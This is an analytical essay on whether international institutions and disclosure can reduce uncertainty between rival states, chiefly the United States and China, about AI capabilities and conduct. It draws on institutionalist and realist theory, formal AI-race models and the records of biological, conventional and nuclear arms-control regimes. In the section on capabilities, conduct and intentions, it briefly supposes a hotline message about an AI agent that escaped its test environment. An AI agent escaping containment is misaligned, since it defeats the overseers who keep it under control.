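# Reducing uncertainty about rival states' AI capabilities and conduct through institutions

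## How international institutions are supposed to reduce uncertainty between rivals

International institutions, which scholars of international relations also call regimes, are lasting sets of rules, procedures and bodies through which states deal with one issue. The standard examples come from economics: the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the rules for tariffs after the Second World War, and the Bretton Woods system, which did the same for exchange rates. One school of scholars, the institutionalists, has argued since the early 1980s that states cooperate more when institutions let them see what other states can do and are doing. Advanced artificial intelligence is a new and difficult case for this claim, because the United States and China each worry about what the other has built and cannot check by satellite, as they can with missiles.

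The worry centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on huge quantities of data, and nobody, including the company, can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Testers have to find out through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as write working attack code, or of how it behaves. Who can run these tests depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished system, so a foreign government can download the model and test it for as long as it likes. Other developers keep the parameters and sell access over the internet. Foreign governments have no access to a model that a company uses only in-house.

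### Why states miss deals that would suit them both

The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the institutionalist argument its classic form. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) asked why governments would build a regime when they could strike agreements one at a time. He answered by inverting a well-known result in economics. Ronald Coase had shown in 1960 that two parties can bargain to an efficient outcome without an authority to order it, provided that the law settles who is liable for damage, both have perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) illustrated this with a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. Cleaning up would cost the factory $10,000, while drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000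 to stop, and both come out ahead.

Now suppose that only the factory's owner knows what cleaning up would cost. The owner has reason to quote $19,000, the laundry has reason to doubt any figure the owner gives, and the deal may fall through even though both would have gained. Keohane argues that world politics is always more or less like this. No world government decides who is liable, information is hard to get and unevenly held, and negotiating takes time and resources. Regimes would be pointless if Coase's conditions held, but without them states with compatible interests can still fail to agree, which Keohane called political market failure.

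He thought the lack of information was the most important of these defects, and he borrowed three terms from economists to describe what goes wrong: asymmetric information, moral hazard and irresponsibility.

Asymmetric information means that one side knows more than the other and both are aware of it. The standard example is the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon", but knows that the seller can, offers little or walks away, so sound cars go unsold. The harm comes more from the buyer's suspicion than from ignorance alone. Similar suspicion could block an agreement between rival states. If one government proposed a mutual ban on AI models that can break into computer networks, the other could not see which models the proposer's companies had yet to release. It might well conclude that the proposer already had such a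 model and wanted to preserve its lead, and so refuse a limit that would have made both countries safer.

Moral hazard arises when an agreement encourages worse behaviour, as property insurance may make owners careless. Keohane gave the example of large banks, which make riskier loans when they expect the central bank to rescue them. The same problem could arise if two states agreed to warn each other of accidents with AI systems and to delay retaliation. A developer that expects this delay has less reason to contain its experiments. Unless someone monitors how it runs them, the other state bears the added risk without knowing it.

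Keohane uses "irresponsibility" to mean making promises, even in good faith, that one may be unable to keep. A government might pledge that no company on its soil will release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and mean it, while having no way to inspect what those companies train. Keohane also makes a related point that the states most eager to join a scheme tend to be those that expect to get more out of it than they put in. His example is research sharing, where weak states have much to gain and little to give. Similarly, a country without a frontier developer loses nothing by joining an exchange of AI test results, but the exchange is worth little unless the few countries that have such developers join too.

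### What a regime adds

An international regime can change what its members know about each other, but it has no police to make them honest. Keohane likened regimes to informal understandings among a few large firms, which no court would enforce. Rules set a common standard for judging behaviour, and regular meetings give governments a place to apply it, so each acquires a reputation that it has an interest in keeping. A secretariat can gather facts and share them more or less equally with all members. Monitoring reduces moral hazard. When one regime covers many issues, a state that cheats on one risks retaliation on the others. Officials who deal with each other month after month also learn how the other side thinks. In the trade and monetary regimes Keohane had in mind, one government's supposedly confidential papers could end up in front of another government's officials.

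Keohane valued familiarity so highly because talk alone proves little. Governments train their diplomats to convey only what the government wants, but a partner needs to know how badly the other government wants an agreement and whether it would keep to it in bad times. He concluded that secrecy can be a handicap. Open governments leak and contradict themselves, but outsiders can check their commitments from many angles. A closed government may be sincere and still be unable to prove it, so its partners discount its offers. With AI, the secrecy is partly commercial, because companies that build frontier models guard their results however open their government is.

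Two limits of the theory matter for a technology this secretive. Reputation restrains only conduct that others can observe, a condition Keohane mentioned in a footnote. Regimes are also harder to start than to maintain, because the mistrust that makes them useful also makes them difficult to found. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) treats this obstacle as decisive for strategic AI. It finds no meaningful regime in that area and attributes this partly to the absence of transparency about capabilities and intentions. The paper thus treats transparency as a precondition for regimes, while Keohane treats it largely as something they produce. Both can be right if rivals can start with a small arrangement and build on it. In September 2026, eleven months after the paper appeared, the United States and China agreed on a line for reporting serious AI incidents, which could be such a start.

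### Why a rival's word is not enough

Keohane's argument does not explain why states with so much to gain do not simply tell each other the truth. Fearon (1995) offered an answer in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He reasoned that because war is costly for everyone, two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. For example, two states might dispute $100, with war costing each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects 50 − 20 = $30 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects 100 − 20 = $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

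The general case follows from the same figures. Say that state A puts its own chance of victory at *p* and state B puts its own at *r*. A peaceful split exists only while

(100*p* − 20) + (100*r* − 20) ≤ 100, which means *p* + *r* ≤ 1.4.

When the two states agree about their relative strength, *p* and *r*, their estimates of their own chances of winning, add up to exactly 1 and there is plenty of room for a deal. Private information can push the sum higher, because each state knows of weapons, plans or allies that its opponent has left out of its estimate.

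Rival states would both gain from sharing information, but each also wants the better deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that the rival cannot prepare. Fearon modeled this as a simple game. State A decides how much to take from B without knowing what B would fight over, and B may first announce what it considers vital. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, it will say whatever makes A take least, whether it is timid or resolute. A knows this and ignores the announcement, so the risk of war does not change. His historical example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

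A signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state might not want to send it. Mobilising troops can meet that standard, though it may also cause a war. A ministry's statement that its laboratories lead the world, or lag behind, does not meet it. An evaluation that the rival can repeat is much more informative, because a state can hardly fake a model's ability to solve hard problems. But such an evaluation guards only against exaggeration, since a state can quite easily conceal an ability by withholding its best model.

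Even perfect candour would not remove every danger. Fearon also described commitment problems, in which one side would have a reason to break its word later, however well the parties understand each other now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies both mechanisms to states racing towards superintelligent AI and gives more weight to commitment problems. That seems plausible, because a state about to gain a decisive lead has no obvious way to bind itself not to use it. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, adds that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ends in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A channel that removed some private information would therefore at best make war less likely.

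### The realist objection and the reply

Realists doubt that institutions do much even to improve the odds of cooperation. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that institutions mostly mirror the distribution of power, since the strongest states shape them to keep or enlarge their share of it. In his view, states can never be sure of one another's intentions, which can quickly turn from benign to malign. He granted that cheating is a real barrier to cooperation and that rules can help against it in trade. In military affairs, though, a single betrayal can mean destruction, and few governments will run that risk for the sake of later cooperation. Even if no state cheated, states would still worry about relative gains, because a deal that benefits both sides may leave the rival comparatively stronger. He cited Stephen Krasner's study of global communications,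 in which governments cared little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. He thought this worry extends to all commerce because economic strength feeds military strength, and it applies strongly to general-purpose AI. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still describes great-power competition as endemic.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, argued that institutions can matter in security too. If realists are right that states must assume the worst because they lack better information, then anything that provides it should matter to realists most of all. Reliable figures on who is gaining what would also be useful to a state that fears falling behind. Keohane and Martin claimed only that institutions sometimes matter, in conjunction with power, and they conceded that institutions make no difference between two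 states whose interests are perfectly opposed. The United States and China are not quite in that position over AI, if only because an accident could hurt both, so the argument's logic seems sound to that extent. The evidence is weaker for this case. Their example of useful disclosure was the military spending and capacities of alliance members, and the studies they cited concerned oil pollution at sea, the European Court of Justice, NATO and European sanctions on Argentina. In none of these did military rivals open their most sensitive programmes to each other.

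### Capabilities, conduct and intentions

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of information in mind. Mearsheimer stressed intentions, while Keohane and Martin had their strongest case on military spending and forces. For AI, it helps to distinguish capabilities, conduct and intentions. Capability information describes what a state's or a company's AI systems can do. Conduct information covers which models states and companies train, under what safeguards, where they deploy them and what has gone wrong. Intentions are what they mean to do next. No test measures intentions, so outsiders have to infer them from conduct over time and from what a state is willing to give up.

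A channel, meaning any arrangement that carries information about AI from one state to another, may cover only capabilities, only conduct or only intentions. If American testers download a Chinese open-weight model and find that it writes dangerous attack code, they learn about a capability, but not whether the Chinese military uses the model or whether its developer has a better one in reserve. A hotline message about an AI agent that escaped its test environment would give information about conduct but leave the agent's full abilities unclear. A joint declaration that humans should control nuclear weapons concerns intentions, and by Fearon's reasoning it proves little unless the signatories sacrifice or risk something by making it, or let others check their conduct. Some formal models of AI races suggest that knowing a rival's strength without knowing its plans may alarm a state more than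 it reassures it. Openness sufficient to show compliance may also expose a state to attack or copying.

Four questions therefore apply to any channel, namely what it reports (capabilities, conduct or intentions), who supplies the information, who checks it, and whether the rival receives it. The supplier matters because a government may want to mislead, or may not know what its own companies have built. For checking, Keohane looked to secretariats for unbiased facts. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) starts from the premise that great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, and suggests that technologically capable middle powers could certify them instead. The last question matters because allies who exchange test results may understand each other very well while the rival, whether Beijing or Washington, learns nothing.

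## When knowing a rival's AI capabilities lowers danger and when it raises it

Disclosing AI capabilities could make war between rivals less likely and an AI accident more likely. Keohane and Fearon both start from the harm that follows when states know too little about each other, and Fearon uses this to explain war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to build powerful AI, in which the risk of an accident that hurts everyone tends to grow as competitors learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

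### A race in which safety costs speed

The model has *n* teams, which could be companies or states. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

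A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability counts compared with recklessness. When µ is 2, the range of capabilities is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

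Suppose two teams at full enmity know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. In the model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the leader wins ties. The weaker team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it is willing to drop all precautions and score 0.7. The leader can match that score with a safety level of 0.2, so it wins with an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its score would fall to 0.6, and the weaker team could win with 0.65 by keeping a safety level of 0.05. The weaker team would prefer that 5% chance of success to getting nothing. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the leader can win with a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

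Armstrong and colleagues give the general formula with little explanation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Say that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the weaker team must take slightly less safety than *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It stays behind as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

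The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead, Δ, is larger than the enmity, *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the safety level equals the lead. In the first example, halving enmity to 0.5 would double the leader's safety to 0.4 and cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

### What each team knows

If each of two teams knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team with capability 0.9 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.45 whatever its rival's capability, and it wins both of the races above with a 55% chance of disaster. Learning the rival's capability raises that chance to 80% when the rival is close behind and lowers it to 20% when the rival is far behind.

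Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Two such teams choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. Taking slightly less safety raises a team's chance of winning, but adds risk in the races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(2*e*). Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas for the three conditions give these chances of disaster:

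| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition, but no international channel can restore it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Today's developers know far more about where they stand. A channel can move rivals from knowing only their own capabilities to knowing everyone's, and for this step the abstract's claim that danger increases with knowledge is too sweeping. In the first row of the table the step makes no difference, and in the last it makes the race safer, a possibility the body of the paper acknowledges. By the paper's formulas,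 the step makes the race safer whenever µ < *e* < 1, for any number of teams.

Disclosure raises the danger in the middle rows, where capability matters more. A team that knows just its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. The chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ² as µ grows. When capabilities are public, a leader takes large risks whenever its rival is close, and the chance of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

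These results depend on several assumptions. The team with the higher score always wins, so it is worth giving up a lot of safety for even a tiny advantage. Capabilities are fixed, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the teams choose once and cannot react, bargain or withdraw. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) changes the last assumption by letting each of two players choose a moratorium, and it also makes the winner uncertain.

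### When a small lead settles little

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, had already dropped the assumption that the better score always wins. They kept the rest of the basic set-up for two states but made winning a matter of probability. If one state's score exceeds the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

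They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

When decisiveness is low or moderate, the race is safer if both states know both capabilities than if each knows only its own. When decisiveness is high, disclosing capabilities makes the race more dangerous, provided that enmity is also high and capabilities vary widely. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, disclosure begins to increase the danger when decisiveness (*m*) reaches 6. This threshold applies only to that example, and even there the difference in danger does not keep growing as decisiveness rises. In the limit where the better score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the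 danger at about 49% with or without disclosure.

Knowing a rival's AI capability can either raise or lower danger because of how states behave in close races. States that know they are level have the most to gain from cutting corners when a small advantage decides the outcome, and they quickly become careful once it no longer does. States that know only their own capability have to guess their rival's, so their choices change more slowly.

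Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race, because the United States was far ahead and did not know it. With Sputnik, accurate information sped up the race instead. The launch showed that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than Washington had thought, and President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, pushed the American programme forward. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they hardly test it, since nobody can measure *m* for a real race.

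For AI, the effect of disclosure depends largely on whether a lead lasts. If developers keep overtaking each other and a few months' advantage changes little, decisiveness is low and disclosure should reduce danger. If AI that speeds up AI research gives the leader a permanent advantage, decisiveness is high, and proof that a rival is equally advanced could be very dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, but that view is now less reassuring. Decisiveness can also rise during a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work accurately. The same channel for sharing information could therefore calm rivals early in a race and alarm them later.

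### Warnings and continuous observation

States may also learn about a rival's capabilities from messages sent for other purposes. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous ability in its AI and decides whether to warn the public, as the American company Anthropic did in April 2026 over its model Claude Mythos Preview. The warning helps defenders, but it is also evidence of progress, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. Suppose such a finding means a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced, and a rival would benefit from speeding up only if the chance were above 50%. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often, and the rival lowers its estimate after a warning to account for this. Unless the reward for warning is large, that estimate is exactly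 50%, and the rival speeds up some of the time.

Warnings can still be worthwhile. If a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to warn implies that the warning reduces that risk on balance. If reporting is subsidized, a laboratory may warn even when doing so does not reduce the risk. Ding also shows that a narrower confidential channel can make each public warning less likely to set off a response. Between states, though, the warning is often meant for the rival, so confidentiality cannot hide the hint from it. The rival's response also depends on the size of the gap, since a lead it cannot hope to close may discourage it.

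All of these models treat disclosure as a single event. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that continuously observe each other and adjust their speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk a shared disaster once the more capable one gets ahead of that research. They can race, or they can pace themselves by keeping their capabilities level with safety research. Each firm keeps pacing because the other would start racing if it stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

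That threat works only if a sprint comes to light in time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay during which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden. If the risk of disaster is low, pacing fails however short the delay. If the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. In between, pacing can survive only up to a certain delay, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Firms may still race however short the delay, so visibility can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. This is a mathematical version of the institutionalists' argument, and it concerns regular information about conduct, which Armstrong and colleagues left out. A single announcement that a rival is level gives a state a reason to hurry, while regular information about the rival's progress gives both states a reason to hold back if the shared danger is large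 enough.

### Enough to show compliance, too little to help an attacker

Steady monitoring of a rival requires access, which can expose much else. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) bases a theory of arms control on this trade-off between transparency and security. When a state might arm in secret, monitoring must make detection likely enough that the expected penalty for cheating outweighs the gain. But inspectors may also learn where the monitored state is weak, and beyond some point the other state does better by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. For example, if compliance requires a 70% chance of detection, but the monitored state can safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance, no deal is possible.

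Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring did not expose a state's weaknesses to its rival, the two states could always strike a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They could monitor each other as closely as necessary, and both would save the cost of an arms race. They could also strike a deal if spies and satellites provided enough information without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build in plain view. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were.

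Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest of their cases. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspecting it thoroughly would have helped his enemies, so Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended the programmes, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. The case fits the theory, except that the model assumes each side knows how much openness the other can safely allow, and American officials largely failed to see how inspections threatened Saddam.

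The severity of the trade-off depends on two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection reveals more when the technology is widely used. Warships are part of a widely used technology but are easy to recognise, so intelligence services can often check limits on them from outside. Nuclear technology is harder to distinguish, because the same enrichment plant can serve a power station or a bomb, but it is separate from most other military activity, so many states accept inspectors inside their facilities.

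Limits on a technology are hard to verify when its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and it is widely integrated. By the 1980s this was true of spacecraft. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could in principle approach and damage a satellite, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove that it would not. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could expose information too sensitive to reveal.

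### Applying the trade-off to AI

AI has both problems to an unusual degree. A model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in an enemy's, and the same model may serve banks, hospitals and an army. Satellites are little help. Closer access carries a danger that missile inspections did not, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy the finished system. Even letting a rival query a model may help it collect answers for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

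An agreement with a narrow purpose might still work. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, but then realised that it could not accept the same inspections of its own sites. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied partly on a sensor at one factory, which showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The equivalent for AI would be an evaluation on the developer's own computers that reported only whether a model exceeded an agreed level of ability. A third party could run it, but Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to trust that party not to conceal violations or leak secrets. The CIA's penetration of inspection teams in Iraq is a good reason to doubt that they could.

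Even a pass-or-fail result could affect the race. If two states both report models just below the limit, each learns that their capabilities are close, which is the dangerous case in a decisive race if the agreement later collapses. Rules about conduct, such as a ban on certain attacks or a duty to report accidents, require less access to models, but a violation may become visible only after the damage is done.

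### Information about safety itself

None of these models includes one rival teaching another how to make AI safer. Ding's warnings come closest, since defenders can act on them. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, but a shared method might reduce that loss. If it halved the loss for both teams in the first worked example, the team with a lead of 0.2 could choose a safety level of 0.4 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60% without either side learning more about the other's capability.

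In practice, information about safety overlaps with information about capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. Making safety easier to achieve could also draw in states that would otherwise have waited. Armstrong and colleagues do not include the choice to wait in their model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models the decision to deploy a technology before anyone has learned how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging rival is not very capable, the lagging rival holds back unless it catches up. Helping it catch up could therefore remove its reason to wait.

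*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for coming first are high, whether it prevents a race depends on how far ahead the leader is. The leader would therefore need a fair idea of its rival's capabilities to judge whether the offer was worth making.

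## What earlier weapons declarations revealed

The models of AI races assume that information reaches the rival and is true. Governments that feared each other have exchanged reports about their weapons for decades, and those reports were often untrue. Under the treaty banning biological weapons, states file yearly reports that nobody checks. In Europe, states exchanged figures on their armies and let foreign officers visit or fly over to look. Under nuclear safeguards, professional inspectors compare what a state declares with what they measure on site.

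### Biological weapons: reports without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, but in 1986 its members agreed to send each other annual reports, called confidence-building measures, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about their laboratories. A conference in 1991 expanded the reports, and the forms are still based on the annex to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1992). States report their highest-security laboratories and biodefence programmes (form A), unusual outbreaks of disease (B), their policy on publishing research (C), relevant laws (E), any offensive or defensive weapons work since 1946 (F) and vaccine factories (G). In 2011 members dropped form D, which covered contacts between scientists.

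The convention has nearly 190 members. Its support office received a record 113 reports for the 2024 round and had received 102 in 2025 by mid-August, according to its briefing in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Thirty-five members had never reported, down from 62 in 2020. About 65% of the 2025 reports were open only to member governments. A rival state is usually a member and can read these reports, but outside scientists who might spot an omission cannot.

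Few officials seem to read the reports either. In late 2024 the office polled about 60 of the national officials who deal with them. Only 7% regularly looked at other states' reports, and 59% hardly ever or never did. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists a lack of analysis among the system's weaknesses, as well as doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

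Soviet reports justified those doubts. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 but did not declare its biological weapons programme, then the largest in the world. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes, left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, deputy head of the organisation that ran the institutes, followed in 1992. After President Boris Yeltsin banned biological weapons work in April 1992, the newspaper *Izvestiya* ran the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way", which is listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

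Russia acknowledged the programme only half-heartedly, and several well-known official statements, read closely, admit neither an offensive programme nor a breach of the treaty. Russia made biological weapons a crime in 1993, removed the offence in 1996 and partly restored it in 2003. It declared none of these changes, although form E is meant for reporting them. It still denies having a stockpile or doing illegal work, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* records, and Western officials still have doubts.

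In a paper published by the United Nations (2022), Russia called the annual reports the only mechanism for transparency under the convention and objected that states were not open about biodefence work outside their own territory. In August 2025 it proposed a new form for declaring military biological work in other countries. The reports cannot settle such a dispute, because nobody has the authority to check them. The support office stressed that states never designed them as a test of compliance.

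### Armies in Europe: visits and overflights

The Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990 and last revised in 2011, applies to the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Each state sends the others yearly figures on its units, troops and major weapons. A state must announce an exercise 42 days ahead if at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks take part, and invite observers if at least 13,000 troops do. Other members can send inspectors for up to 48 hours, but no state has to accept more than three such inspections a year.

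Russia could get around these rules. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the threshold at which they would have had to invite observers, while Western governments thought the true number was several times higher. The document also waives the 42 days' notice for exercises that surprise the troops taking part. In February 2014 Russia held a surprise exercise with 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea.

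Members can also demand that another member explain unusual troop movements within 48 hours. Ukraine did so on 11 February 2022. Russia did not answer, and it invaded on 24 February. Its silence was a bad sign, but satellite photographs had already shown the troops for months. In 2023 Russia also stopped sending its yearly figures.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. The visiting state gave 72 hours' notice, used limited-resolution cameras and other sensors, and made the images available to every member. The treaty took effect only in 2002 because Russia delayed ratification. *Promoting Peace with Information* (Lindley 2006) attributes the delay partly to the fighting in Chechnya and to Russia's wish to hide how far its forces had decayed, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why states refuse inspection.

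The Open Skies Treaty eventually had 34 members, which flew more than 1,500 observation flights. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and along part of its border with Georgia. The United States cited these restrictions when it left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, about two months before it invaded Ukraine.

It is hard to show that the flights changed anyone's mind. In a review that ends in 2005, Lindley found only one clear case, and it came from a separate agreement between Hungary and Romania. In March 1990, almost 20,000 ethnic Hungarians and Romanians clashed in Transylvania, a Romanian region that had belonged to Hungary. The two governments settled the main points of the agreement in three days and signed it in May 1991. It allowed each side four flights a year. The treaty's Hungarian negotiator called its effects "enormous",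 and an American official who worked on Open Skies agreed that the flights had calmed people, though neither was a disinterested witness. Lindley suspected that the flights provided the appearance of openness as much as new facts, but both governments wanted to show their publics and foreign investors that the region was stable.

### Nuclear safeguards: checking what a state declares

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count fuel rods, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If the state's records show 100 kilograms of uranium and the inspectors find 90, the state has to explain the difference.

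This method can catch a state that takes material from a declared site, but before 1991 it did little to detect sites a state kept secret. Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly found its declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors were visiting. Israel had so little faith in the inspections that it bombed a reactor there in 1981.

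After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm, and inspectors gained the right to enter any site without notice. Iraq accepted this access only because it had lost the war. In June 1991 the inspectors used it to find plutonium and an enrichment programme, neither of which Iraq had declared, and Iraqi forces fired warning shots at one team.

The IAEA began inspections in North Korea in 1992 to check the country's first declaration, and its analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Inspectors asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. Within about a year, the inspections had shown other governments that the declaration was probably false, though they did not stop the programme. The written declaration was useful even though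 it was wrong, because inspectors could compare it with physical evidence.

The IAEA responded to these failures with an additional protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Inspectors still depend on tips about where to look. In 2002, Iranian exiles, American intelligence and a private group using commercial satellite photographs helped expose secret nuclear sites in Iran. When inspectors visited the enrichment plant at Natanz in early 2003, they found it much larger than expected.

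### What made reports informative

Independent checking made the greatest difference. The Soviet Union and North Korea both had strong reasons to lie, but only North Korea had to let outsiders take samples. In *Sources of Transparency* (1998), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell attributed the quality of reports to the incentives and capacities of those who supply them. Honest reporting does little harm to a state that follows the rules, but a violator can expect to be punished for it, so self-reports are least reliable about serious violations unless someone else can report on them too.

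Reporting can also be a burden, even for honest governments. A third of the officials in the biological weapons poll said they spent more than two weeks on their country's report. In many countries, they had no legal power to demand the facts they needed from other ministries or laboratories. Participation has grown since the support office began offering more training, which suggests that some of the states that had not reported lacked the means to do so and were not hiding anything.

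States are more willing to accept that burden if they get something back. Mitchell's earlier work on oil pollution at sea describes a European system in which port authorities shared the results of their ship inspections every day. They had reason to take part because the shared records helped them choose which ships to inspect next. Open Skies offered a similar benefit to countries without spy satellites, and to Russia as its satellites declined. The biological weapons reports give states little in return, and CBW Events (2025) suggests that uncertainty about what the reports achieve may discourage states from filing them.

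Whether a report affects the state that files it also depends on how others use it. *Transparency for governance* (Mitchell 2011) argues that disclosure changes behaviour when recipients respond in ways that alter the discloser's incentives. Those responses need not be friendly. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia, and the British foreign secretary told the Russian tsar about it the next day. Russia then made Prussia back down. Lindley uses the episode to show that openness can prevent a war by making a threat clear, even if it reassures no one.

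He tested such effects in five main cases: the Concert of Europe (the great powers' meetings after 1814) and UN peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. On the whole, transparency was moderately helpful and rarely harmful. Its effect on unwarranted fears was weak in the Concert, weak to moderate in Cyprus and the Golan Heights, and moderate to strong in Namibia and Cambodia. In Cambodia, where most people had few other reliable sources, UN broadcasts countered a rumour that the pencils in polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal people's votes. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already knew most of what inspectors could tell them, and in Cyprus the two sides were often too suspicious to believe the UN.

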